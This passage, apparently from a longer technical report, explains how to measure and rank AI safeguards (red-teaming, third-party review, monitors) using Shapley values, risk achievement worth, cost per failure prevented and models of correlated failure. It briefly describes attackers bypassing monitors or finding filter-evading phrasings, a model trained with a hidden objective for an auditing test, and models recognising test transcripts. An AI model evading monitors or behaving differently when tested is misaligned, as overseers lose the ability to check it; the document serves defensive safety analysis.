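Together, the three safeguards in the example prevent 96.2 failures a year. A developer may want to divide this total among the teams responsible, but each safeguard's credit in the event tree depended on which came first. Removing one safeguard at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because the resulting increases in failures (5.7, 3.8 and 16.2) add up to only 25.7.

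The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the general problem in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Applied to safeguards, the method involves adding them one at a time in every possible order, counting how many further failures each prevents when added, and averaging each safeguard's counts across all the orders.

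| Order of adding | Red-teaming | Review | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, review, monitor | 60 | 20 | 16.2 |
| Red-teaming, monitor, review | 60 | 3.8 | 32.4 |
| Review, red-teaming, monitor | 30 | 50 | 16.2 |
| Review, monitor, red-teaming | 5.7 | 50 | 40.5 |
| Monitor, red-teaming, review | 11.4 | 3.8 | 81 |
| Monitor, review, red-teaming | 5.7 | 9.5 | 81 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **28.8** | **22.85** | **44.55** |

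Every row adds up to 96.2, and so do the averages. The monitor gets 46% of the credit, the red team 30% and the reviewers 24%.

The same calculation has a compact formula. Let v(S) be the number of failures a year that a set S of safeguards prevents, s the number of safeguards in S, and n the number of all safeguards. The Shapley value of safeguard i is a sum over every set S that doesn't contain i:

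share of i = sum of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

For the monitor, this gives 81/3 + 32.4/6 + 40.5/6 + 16.2/3 = 44.55. The number of sets doubles with each added safeguard, from eight for three safeguards to more than a million for twenty. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses Shapley values to trace the causes of faults and approximates the values for this reason. Most AI deployments have few enough safeguards to calculate them exactly.

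The case for Shapley's method is that it is the only division that meets the four conditions listed in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). The shares must add up to the total. Two players who contribute equally to every coalition must get equal shares, and a player who never contributes must get nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games. This condition would let a developer calculate credit separately for fraud and for weapons and then sum the two.

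The random order used to calculate the Shapley value is a convention for fairness, since a red team always works before a monitor. In some hardware systems, the random order has a physical meaning. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip showed that if components are equally likely to fail in any order and nobody repairs them, a component's Shapley value equals the probability that its failure brings the system down.

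The credit a safeguard receives is a poor guide to whether a developer can drop it. In one of Shapley's examples, a matching pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If two traders each hold a right glove and a third holds the only left one, each trader with a right glove is credited with about 17 cents, even though either one could leave without reducing the total.

Redundant safeguards behave in the same way. Suppose the developer buys a second monitor that catches exactly the same events as the first. The failure rate stays at 3.8, and dropping either monitor would change nothing, so each has a RAW of 1. Yet each gets a Shapley share of about 27.7. Together the two monitors get 55.4 of the 96.2, up from 44.55 for the single monitor, and the shares of the red team and the reviewers shrink. A team could therefore get more credit by splitting its work into overlapping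 parts.

Shapley values are therefore suited to reporting what a set of safeguards has achieved, and perhaps to dividing a reward. To decide whether to keep a safeguard, a developer needs the failure rate without it, or its RAW. To decide whether to improve one, the developer needs to know how much a feasible improvement would reduce the failure rate.

### Ranking by cost

Importance measures often don't show which safeguard to improve. Suppose the monitor checked every event and missed 19% of them. The tree would be a pure AND chain, in which the failure rate is the trigger frequency multiplied by three miss probabilities. Halving any of the three would halve the rate and prevent 1.9 failures a year. Reducing any of them to zero would eliminate failures, so FV would be 100% for all three. The ranking in such a chain has to depend on what each improvement costs and how much improvement is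 attainable. For example, if the red team could reduce its misses from 40% to 30%, failures would fall by a quarter, and if the reviewers could reduce theirs from 50% to 25%, failures would fall by half.

Birnbaum importance appears to break the tie because it compares equal percentage-point changes in miss probability. Lowering the actual monitor's miss probability from 10% to 9% prevents 0.18 failures a year, while lowering the red team's from 40% to 39% prevents about 0.10. These changes would eliminate a tenth of the monitor's misses but only a fortieth of the red team's, so there is little reason to expect them to cost the same.

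Nuclear regulators have long considered cost alongside risk. *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development* (Andrews, Gallucci and colleagues, 1983) describes a method for estimating how fixing a reactor safety issue would affect risk, radiation dose and cost. The estimates only needed to be good enough to set priorities.

The cost of an AI safeguard should include its false alarms. A more sensitive monitor flags more harmless uses, which takes up reviewers' time and drives away customers. The invented figures below assume that each false alarm costs $20. They leave out false alarms from red-teaming and review, where engineers lose time on reported flaws that turn out to be harmless.

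| Improvement | Direct cost a year | Extra false alarms a year | Total cost a year | Failures prevented a year | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the red team's misses | $600,000 | 0 | $600,000 | 1.9 | $316,000 |
| Halve the reviewers' misses | $1,000,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 | 1.9 | $526,000 |
| Halve the monitor's misses | $150,000 | 10,000 | $350,000 | 0.9 | $389,000 |
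| Halve the monitor's coverage gap | $250,000 | 1,000 | $270,000 | 0.9 | $300,000 |

Better detection by the monitor would be by far the cheapest option, at $167,000 per failure prevented, if there were no false alarms. When false alarms are included, it ranks third. It produces about 11,000 of them for each serious failure it prevents, and it may do worse than these figures suggest. If the extra alarms overwhelm the staff who check them, the staff will take longer to reach real alarms and will reach some too late, which raises the miss probability again.

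The ranking can change after the first purchase. Once the developer has halved the coverage gap, better detection applies to more events and would prevent 0.95 failures a year, at $368,000 each. Better red-teaming would now prevent fewer failures than before, 1.45 a year at $414,000 each, because the monitor already stops more of the events that red-teaming would have prevented. Better detection now ranks ahead of better red-teaming, so the developer should recalculate the table after each step.

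Choosing the improvement with the lowest cost per failure prevented can also waste part of a fixed budget. A developer with $600,000 who started by fixing the coverage gap would prevent 0.9 failures a year and have $330,000 left, too little for any other improvement. Spending the same budget on the red team would prevent 1.9 failures a year. A developer with only a few options can easily compare every affordable combination.

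To decide whether to drop a safeguard, the developer divides the money saved by the failures added. If third-party review costs $1.9 million a year and dropping it would double failures from 3.8 to 7.6 a year, the developer would save $500,000 per additional failure. The developer could then spend $600,000 to halve the number of flaws the red team misses, which would bring failures back to 3.8 a year and still save $1.3 million. These figures hold only if the reviewers find half of the flaws the red team misses. If they find more than half, the current failure rate is below 3.8 and the swap would increase it.

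## How shared causes of failure change the ranking

The figure of 3.8 serious failures a year comes from multiplying miss probabilities as if the safeguards failed independently, which makes any stack of safeguards look very strong. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of failure. If ten much weaker safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, they will all fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail together, the chance of failure is still 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

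### Measuring how often two safeguards miss together

The miss correlation, or phi (φ), measures how far the misses of two safeguards coincide. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same things, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For two safeguards with miss probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

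The product p₁p₂ is the answer under independence, and the rest is the correction for dependence.

If phi between red-teaming and review is 0.5 in the worked example, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.32. On average, 6.4 of the twenty flaws survive testing instead of 4, and the failure rate rises from 3.8 to 6.1 a year. The reviewers still miss half of all flaws, but they miss 81% of those the red team missed. Losing the review would multiply failures by 1.24 instead of 2.

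Phi can reach 1 only if both safeguards miss equally often. With miss rates of 40% and 50%, the maximum is 0.82, where the reviewers miss every flaw that the red team misses, so the rate is 7.6 a year with or without review. At the minimum of −0.82, the reviewers find every flaw that the red team misses, so no flaw survives.

In these cases the order of the three safeguards stays the same. It can change if the shared cause of failure also affects the monitor. Suppose the developer trains the monitor on attacks that the red team collected. The monitor might then miss 20% of the events from flaws the red team missed and about 3% of the events from other flaws, while its average miss rate over all twenty flaws is still 10%. The table shows each safeguard's risk achievement worth (RAW) in these cases.

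| | All misses independent | Red team and reviewers, phi = 0.5 | Red team and reviewers, phi = 0.82 | Monitor trained on the red team's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year with all three | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| RAW of red-teaming | 2.5 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| RAW of third-party review | 2.0 | 1.24 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RAW of the monitor | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

In the last column, review ranks above red-teaming, even though the red team still finds more flaws. The order changes once the monitor misses more than about 15% of the events caused by flaws the red team missed. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal this change.

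Dependence also affects how many failures an improvement prevents. With phi at 0.5, the reviewers miss about ten flaws, of which the red team found 3.6 and also missed 6.4. If better training helps the reviewers find the 3.6 that the red team found, their miss probability falls from 50% to 32%, but the developer prevents no additional failures. If the training instead helps them find 3.6 of the flaws that both groups missed, their miss probability falls by the same amount and the developer prevents 3.4 failures a year. A target such as "reduce the reviewers' misses by a third" is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies which misses.

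Shared causes of failure also change the earlier decision about dropping review. If the safeguards fail independently, dropping the $1.9 million review saves $500,000 for each additional failure. With phi at 0.5, it saves about $1.3 million for each. If the developer then spends $600,000 to halve the red team's misses, failures fall to 3.8 a year, compared with 6.1 before review was dropped, and the developer still saves a net $1.3 million.

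Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour safety techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if they fail more often. The example supports this, since an independent reviewer who misses 80% of all flaws would be as useful to this developer as the present reviewers, who miss 50% but share the red team's blind spots.

A given phi raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when each safeguard rarely fails. Two filters that each miss one event in a thousand would both miss one in a million if they failed independently. With a phi of 0.02, they would both miss about 21 in a million. The same phi between red-teaming and review would raise the failure rate by only about 2%. Developers who want to claim very low failure rates therefore have to rule out correlations that would be too small to matter for red-teaming and review.

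### A shared component

Safeguards may fail together because they depend on the same thing. A red team and an outside reviewer may use the same automated attack tool, or a monitor may run on the same language model that it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI systems can share: training data, an underlying model, training and safety procedures, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying a monitor from a different vendor removes only some of this overlap, since vendors train on much the same public data. If the standard is wrong, an output can pass every check and still be harmful.

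Engineers usually describe shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that are due to a common cause. Let γ be the probability that a common cause defeats both of two similar safeguards, and q the miss probability of each when no common cause is present. Then

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × q²

and beta is γ divided by the safeguard's overall miss probability. If each safeguard misses 10% of events and beta is 10%, both miss about 1.8% of events, compared with 1% under independence. So even a modest beta nearly doubles the joint misses. Guidance from IGEM, a British professional body for gas engineers, notes that the basic version of this model applies to simple arrangements of two components where one is enough.

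The worked example has a phi of 0.5 if a common cause hides 5.8 of the twenty flaws from both the red team and the reviewers, perhaps because neither group speaks the language in which those flaws appear. Hiring a second review team with the same skills and the same gap would lower the failure rate from 6.1 to 5.7 a year, and more such teams could never bring it below 5.5. Hiring one team that misses just as many flaws but shares no cause of failure with the others would lower it to 3.1.

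Some safeguards work only if another one does. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes a model in which humanity survives advanced AI if any one of four things goes right: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the AI has safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. But many ways of overseeing a powerful AI, the fourth safeguard, rely on other AI that already has safe goals. If half of them do, and the attempt to give AI safe goals has failed, oversight fails 75% of the time and the chance of disaster rises to 9.4%. If a third rely on safe AI and another third on a ban, it rises to 10.4%. The 50% figures are used only because the true ones are unknown, so the totals mean little, but the increase shows that multiplying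 failure rates without accounting for dependence understates the risk. A developer has the same problem if its monitor relies on the model to report its reasoning honestly.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together without sharing any component, because some flaws are simply harder to find. Ghanem traces this idea to a model by Eckhardt and Lee, who wrote about separately developed versions of a program. Each input x has its own difficulty. If one safeguard misses input x with probability a(x) and the other with probability b(x), then, averaged over all inputs,

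P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. For example, suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 50% overall. Multiplying these rates gives 25% as the share of flaws that both miss, but the true share is 41%, the average of 1% for easy flaws and 81% for hard ones. This gap arises even though the reviewers never influence each other and their results on any particular flaw are independent.

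Removing shared components would not help these two reviewers. Adding more reviewers would help, but slowly. With three, 36.5% of the flaws would still get past every reviewer, and with ten, 17% would.

The covariance can also be negative. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of fraud flaws and 90% of weapons flaws, and the other does the reverse. If there are equally many of each, both reviewers miss 50% overall, as before, but they miss only 9% together. A developer can try to achieve this by telling the outside reviewers where the red team is weak. The reviewers would then be less independent of the red team in the everyday sense, but the two groups would be more useful together. The risk is that the reviewers also adopt the red team's view of what counts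 as a flaw.

Ghanem suggests measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint misses by the rate expected if the misses were independent. In the worked example with a phi of 0.5, this ratio is 0.32 / 0.2, or about 1.6.

### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, introduced in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in it because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

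Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random test cases and compared every output with that of a well-tested reference program.

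Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave fully correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The statistic used to test for independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

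Versions from different universities often failed together, so the students had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing has that effect, flaws that survive a red team will also be unusually hard for whoever looks next to find.

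The experiment used one application, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Still, Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found that the versions often failed together.

Redundancy still brought a large benefit. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on 13. A second version therefore cut failures roughly fiftyfold. If the versions had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 tests, a cut of roughly two-thousandfold. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of such systems may be lower than the theory predicts and that the method needs care.

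### How many reviewers would be enough

A developer can easily run a hundred copies of an AI auditing agent. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use the beta-factor model to examine what the extra copies would add. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three properties: who controls the auditor, how few technical components it shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it ran the same model as the audited system, however strong its legal powers.

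Their main result is that if all the auditors share components with the audited system, the probability that a fault escapes all of them cannot fall below γ, the probability of a miss they all have in common. If each misses 10% of faults and 90% of those misses come from a common cause, at least 9% of faults escape no matter how many auditors there are. An audited system and one truly independent auditor would together miss 1%.

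They also calculate the effective number of reviewers. If n similar reviewers have a pairwise miss correlation of φ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent reviewers, and a hundred count as just under 2. The effective number can never exceed 1/φ. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to a panel of nine AI judges that, according to an earlier study, provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes. This implies a φ of about 0.44.

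The formula comes from survey sampling and describes how reliable an average of several opinions is. It is less suitable for safeguards under an AND gate, where harm occurs only if all of them miss. If each of the nine judges misses 10% of the time, treating them as two independent votes gives a joint miss probability of 1%, while the beta-factor model gives 4.6%.

But the beta-factor model may be wrong for the panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare it with a model in which no component is shared and faults merely vary in difficulty. They set both models to give the same results for one and two reviewers. With three reviewers, 4.65% of faults escape in the beta-factor model and 3.2% in the difficulty model. With nine, 4.64% and 0.94% escape. The difficulty model has no floor, so the beta-factor model's floor is only an upper bound on the damage. A developer who has tested safeguards only in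 pairs therefore cannot tell whether adding more will help. To find out, the developer would need to test at least three of them on the same flaws.

The paper's most striking figure needs similar caution. In its model, an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same AI model family, and reads logs kept by the AI model's provider, catches and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, which gives the 5.9%. The 60% is assumed, and the 9.9% follows from an assumed beta of 0.9. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander don't model what the human auditors might find by themselves, and they state clearly that they measured nothing, so the 5.9% is not evidence of how many faults real audits detect.

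The comparisons between different kinds of audit are more useful, though they depend on the same assumptions. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of faults in the worst case. An internal team with a different model and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about how different models behave. The exact figures could be far off, but using outside reviewers does not guarantee that their blind spots differ from the developer's.

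### Limits on claims about redundant systems

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem by limiting how much reliability an operator can claim by multiplying failure probabilities. *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a "common cause cut-off", the highest reliability that an operator may claim for a single system, however much redundancy it contains. The cut-off is typically a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, though the guide is unclear on whether this means per year or per demand. The regulator accepts claims of a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 only in exceptional cases with a very high level of justification. An operator that needs more reliability should generally add a second system of a different kind.

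The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that extra copies of a system protect against independent failures but not against design errors, software errors, bad maintenance, or a large fire or flood. The draft calls for at least two diverse and independent ways of shutting down a civil reactor. The 2023 guide extends diversity to people and suppliers. It suggests having different teams maintain different systems and, where reasonably practicable, avoiding parts from the same subcontractor.

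The cut-off would rule out the claim that ten stacked safeguards fail only once in ten billion. The lowest failure probability the regulator would credit them with is one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times higher. Even these limits may be too generous for AI, because they apply to an industry with decades of operating records and much of its equipment fails by wearing out. Flaws in an AI model are more like design faults than physical wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that it is reasonable to assume failures are independent when they come from physical wear, but that this assumption does not automatically carry over to software, whose failures come from design faults.

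A fixed limit is also rather arbitrary. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* offers a more flexible method for a pair of diverse software channels, starting from a deliberately pessimistic probability that both fail on a demand and revising it as the pair handles more demands without failing. An AI developer could do this for frequent minor failures, but it would take far too long for very rare ones.

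### An opponent who looks for shared weaknesses

Some failures are accidental, but an attacker can deliberately look for inputs that every safeguard will miss. A reader of an article about Dung and Mai's work in Foom, an online magazine, concluded that studying correlated failures is pointless against an intelligent adversary, who could cause failures that would not normally coincide to happen together.

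The difficulty model supports part of this objection. The joint miss rate is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, and an attacker changes those weights. The two reviewers who find the same flaws hard both miss a flaw 41% of the time on average, but an attacker who uses only hard flaws gets past both 81% of the time. A correlation measured on ordinary traffic or random tests can therefore be far too low. Ghanem reports that Littlewood and Strigini have extended this kind of model to security.

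But the same calculation counts against the claim that correlation doesn't matter. Together, the reviewers with opposite strengths miss 9% of the fraud flaws and 9% of the weapons flaws, so an attacker who knows how well each reviewer catches each kind of flaw gains nothing by choosing between fraud and weapons. This makes complementary safeguards especially valuable against an attacker, and a developer can identify them only by studying which failures coincide.

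Correlation between filters also affects how long an attacker has to search. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a harmful request and two filters that each miss 100 of them. If the filters miss independently, about 10 phrasings get past both, and an attacker who picks at random needs about 100 tries. If they miss the same 100, the attacker needs about 10. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time against independent filters and 88% of the time against identical ones. Once somebody publishes a phrasing that works, independent filters lose this advantage, because others can use that phrasing on their first try. To stop attackers who know which phrasings get past both filters, the developer has to find and block those phrasings, and knowing the average correlation is of little use.

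OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a single very secure layer may be better than many weak ones, because a state with unknown software vulnerabilities could get through any number of consumer firewalls and virus scanners with little extra effort. He adds that layers with less correlated failures could still be very useful, even if each has only a small chance of stopping the attack. This seems right. Ten layers that each stop a strong attacker 10% of the time would together stop 65% of attacks if they were independent, but only 10% if they all depended on the same thing. How close a real attacker comes to making all the layers fail together is an empirical question.

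Attackers can also change the ranking by bypassing a safeguard. Suppose they learn which route avoids the monitor, and the share of harmful events that never reach it rises from 10% to 50%. The failure rate rises from 3.8 to 11 a year, even if all misses are still independent. The monitor's RAW falls from 5.3 to 1.8, which moves it from first place to last, behind red-teaming at 2.5 and review at 2.0. This happens even though the monitor is as accurate as before on the events that reach it. The stolen copies lowered its rank for the same reason.

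### When another safeguard makes things worse

A safeguard whose failures are perfectly correlated with those of existing safeguards can do harm, rather than just add nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004, in work on guards at nuclear sites, that adding redundancy can reduce safety for three reasons. An extra component can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail, such as an additional guard who turns out to be a thief. People may work less carefully because they expect others to catch their mistakes. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

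Engineers have documented versions of the first problem. ONR gives the example that adding pressure-relief valves makes it more likely that at least one will open when needed, but also that one will open when it shouldn't. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components. OscarD adds that more layers create more interactions for attackers to exploit and make it harder to think about the defences as a whole. For instance, a monitoring service that stores every conversation gives thieves a new target.

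False alarms from multiple filters add up, but less so when the filters make the same mistakes. If ten filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block nearly 10% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if their mistakes are identical. Filters diverse enough to catch different attacks may therefore also annoy more customers, and a developer might respond by making all of them less sensitive.

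In the worked example, a little carelessness can cancel the benefit of a correlated safeguard. If the red team relaxes because outside reviewers will also check the system, its miss probability rises. With independent misses, that probability would have to double from 40% to 80% to cancel the reviewers' benefit. With phi at 0.5, it only has to reach about 55%. Similarly, if the developer releases the system more widely because of the review, a 24% increase in triggers would cancel the benefit.

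Sagan's argument does not show that these reactions usually happen. A developer can also guard against some of them, for example by measuring the red team's performance before and after hiring reviewers, or by not telling the team which flaws others will check. The RAW calculation cannot account for such reactions because it holds the other safeguards fixed when one is removed.

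## Estimating what red-teaming and third-party review remove

In the worked example, red-teaming misses 40% of flaws and third-party review misses 50%. A real developer would have to estimate these figures, and counting the flaws each team found isn't enough. A red team that reports 30 flaws has missed 25% of the total if the system had 40, and 90% if it had 300. If the team reports more flaws than last year, it may have improved, or the system may have gotten worse.

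Tests designed to provoke failures are also poor predictors of how models behave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI tests made from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It compared the change in test results from one model to the next with the change in how often real ChatGPT conversations contained each kind of disallowed content. Where the real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance.

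### From flaws found to failures prevented

As the earlier case of one flaw behind 81% of failures showed, the share of flaws a team misses isn't enough. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, handle this by giving each flaw its own miss probability and weighting it by the failures it causes:

share of failures remaining = sum over all flaws of (share of failures the flaw causes) × (chance of missing it)

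Suppose users trigger ten of the twenty flaws nine times a year each and the other ten once each. A red team that misses 20% of the frequent flaws and 60% of the rare ones misses 40% of all flaws but leaves only 24% of the failures. A team that misses 60% of the frequent flaws and 20% of the rare ones also misses 40% of all flaws, but leaves 56% of the failures.

A developer can estimate the weights by searching stored logs for past uses that would have triggered each flaw. This works only for known flaws, and only if people use the new system much as they used the old one.

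Testing on a random sample of real uses automatically weights flaws by how often users trigger them, because flaws triggered more often are more likely to be found. If a flaw has probability q of being triggered in any one use, n trials all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the system in the worked example, where users trigger each flaw five times a year, handles ten million uses a year. Each flaw is then triggered once in two million uses, so even a million random trials would miss a given flaw 61% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues describe a long dispute among software testers, in which critics of random testing argue that it wastes what designers know about where faults are likely to be. For flaws this rare, a red team's deliberate search has a clear advantage, but its results then need separate weights for how often users trigger each flaw.

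The worked example assumes that the developer repairs every flaw found, but some repairs fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that organisations should track each finding, prioritise it, fix it and verify that the fix doesn't cause new problems. Without this process, they write, red-teaming is merely a performance. If a team finds a share d of the flaws and a share h of the fixes hold, then

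effective miss probability = 1 − d × h

If the red team finds 60% of flaws and 80% of the fixes hold, its effective miss probability is 52%, instead of the 40% it would be if every fix held, and the failure rate in the worked example rises from 3.8 to 4.9 a year. A fix to a language model may cover only the examples in the red team's report, so the developer should test the fix on new versions of the same problem.

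### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to measure a miss probability is to plant known flaws in a test copy of the system and count how many the team finds. If it finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated miss probability is 40%. If it also finds 30 real flaws in the same search, the estimated total is 30 / 0.6 = 50 real flaws.

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the miss probability. Catching 12 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%, which corresponds to 1.8 to 6.1 failures a year in the worked example. Estimating the miss probability to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted flaws.

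The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Developers can copy flaws from earlier systems, but somebody has already found those, so the sample leaves out the hardest. The best ones to copy are probably flaws that an earlier red team missed and that surfaced only after release. The searchers shouldn't know how many planted flaws there are, because they might stop once they've found that many.

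In a similar test at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. One planted flaw and four teams are far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a flaw, but the result supports measuring outside reviewers' performance separately for each level of access.

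### Comparing what two teams find

Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

For an AI system, two teams search the same version separately. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and n₁₂ flaws appear on both lists, then

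estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose the teams find 30 and 24 flaws, with 12 in common. The first team found half of the flaws that the second team found, which suggests that it found about half of all flaws and that there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. On this estimate, the miss probability is 50% for the first team and 60% for the second.

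The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. About 11 flaws would remain if 14 were in common, and 28 would remain if 10 were. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes judgement, especially for a language model, where one underlying weakness can produce many different bad answers. A developer who readily counts similar reports as the same flaw will get a larger overlap and a more reassuring estimate.

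The usual order of work also interferes with the estimate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires counts of the defects found by each inspector alone and by both. If the developer repairs the red team's findings before the outside reviewers start, the reviewers can't find any of the same flaws, so there is no overlap to count. For the method to work, both teams have to examine the unrepaired system.

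The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the two teams share blind spots, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. In the version of the worked example with a miss correlation of 0.5 between red-teaming and review, the red team finds 12 of the twenty flaws on average, the reviewers find 10, and about 8.4 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 14, which implies that fewer than one flaw remains, when the true number is 6.4. The developer would expect about 0.6 failures a year and get 6.1. The formula would also underestimate how often each team misses a flaw, giving about 16% instead of 40% for the red team and about 30% instead of 50% for the reviewers.

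The opposite error occurs if the teams divide the work. When one team concentrates on fraud and the other on weapons, few flaws appear on both lists, so the estimated total is too high. Telling the reviewers where the red team is weak may therefore improve the review while making the estimate less accurate.

Other estimators work with many testers. The Frontier Model Forum lists bug bounty programmes, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws, among the ways to test safeguards. If f₁ flaws have exactly one reporter and f₂ have exactly two, a method by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number that nobody has found as

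f₁² / (2 × f₂)

With 20 flaws reported once and 10 reported twice, about 20 remain unfound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a different search problem, mistakenly gives this quotient as the total number instead of the number unseen. It correctly warns that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process could still find. If a bounty programme pays only the first person to report a flaw, however, testers have no reason to submit duplicates, so f₂ (the number of flaws reported twice) is too small and the estimate is too high.

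### When the tests find no failures

A test that finds no failures can still show how high the failure rate might be. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it is approximately

3 / n

OpenAI used the same arithmetic in a study of roughly 100,000 public conversations, where a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

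Two thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, which would still allow 15,000 failures a year at ten million uses. The worked example's 3.8 failures a year equal one in about 2.6 million uses, so a developer would need nearly eight million trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is this low.

The bound applies only to trials that represent real use, so a developer can't calculate it from red-team attacks. The trials also have to be independent, since 1,000 versions of one question test much less than 1,000 different questions. Whoever judges the results has to recognise failures, because overlooking a fifth of them raises the bound from 3/n to 3.75/n.

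A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labeled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This makes it less reassuring when a model passes an obvious test, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests.

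### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

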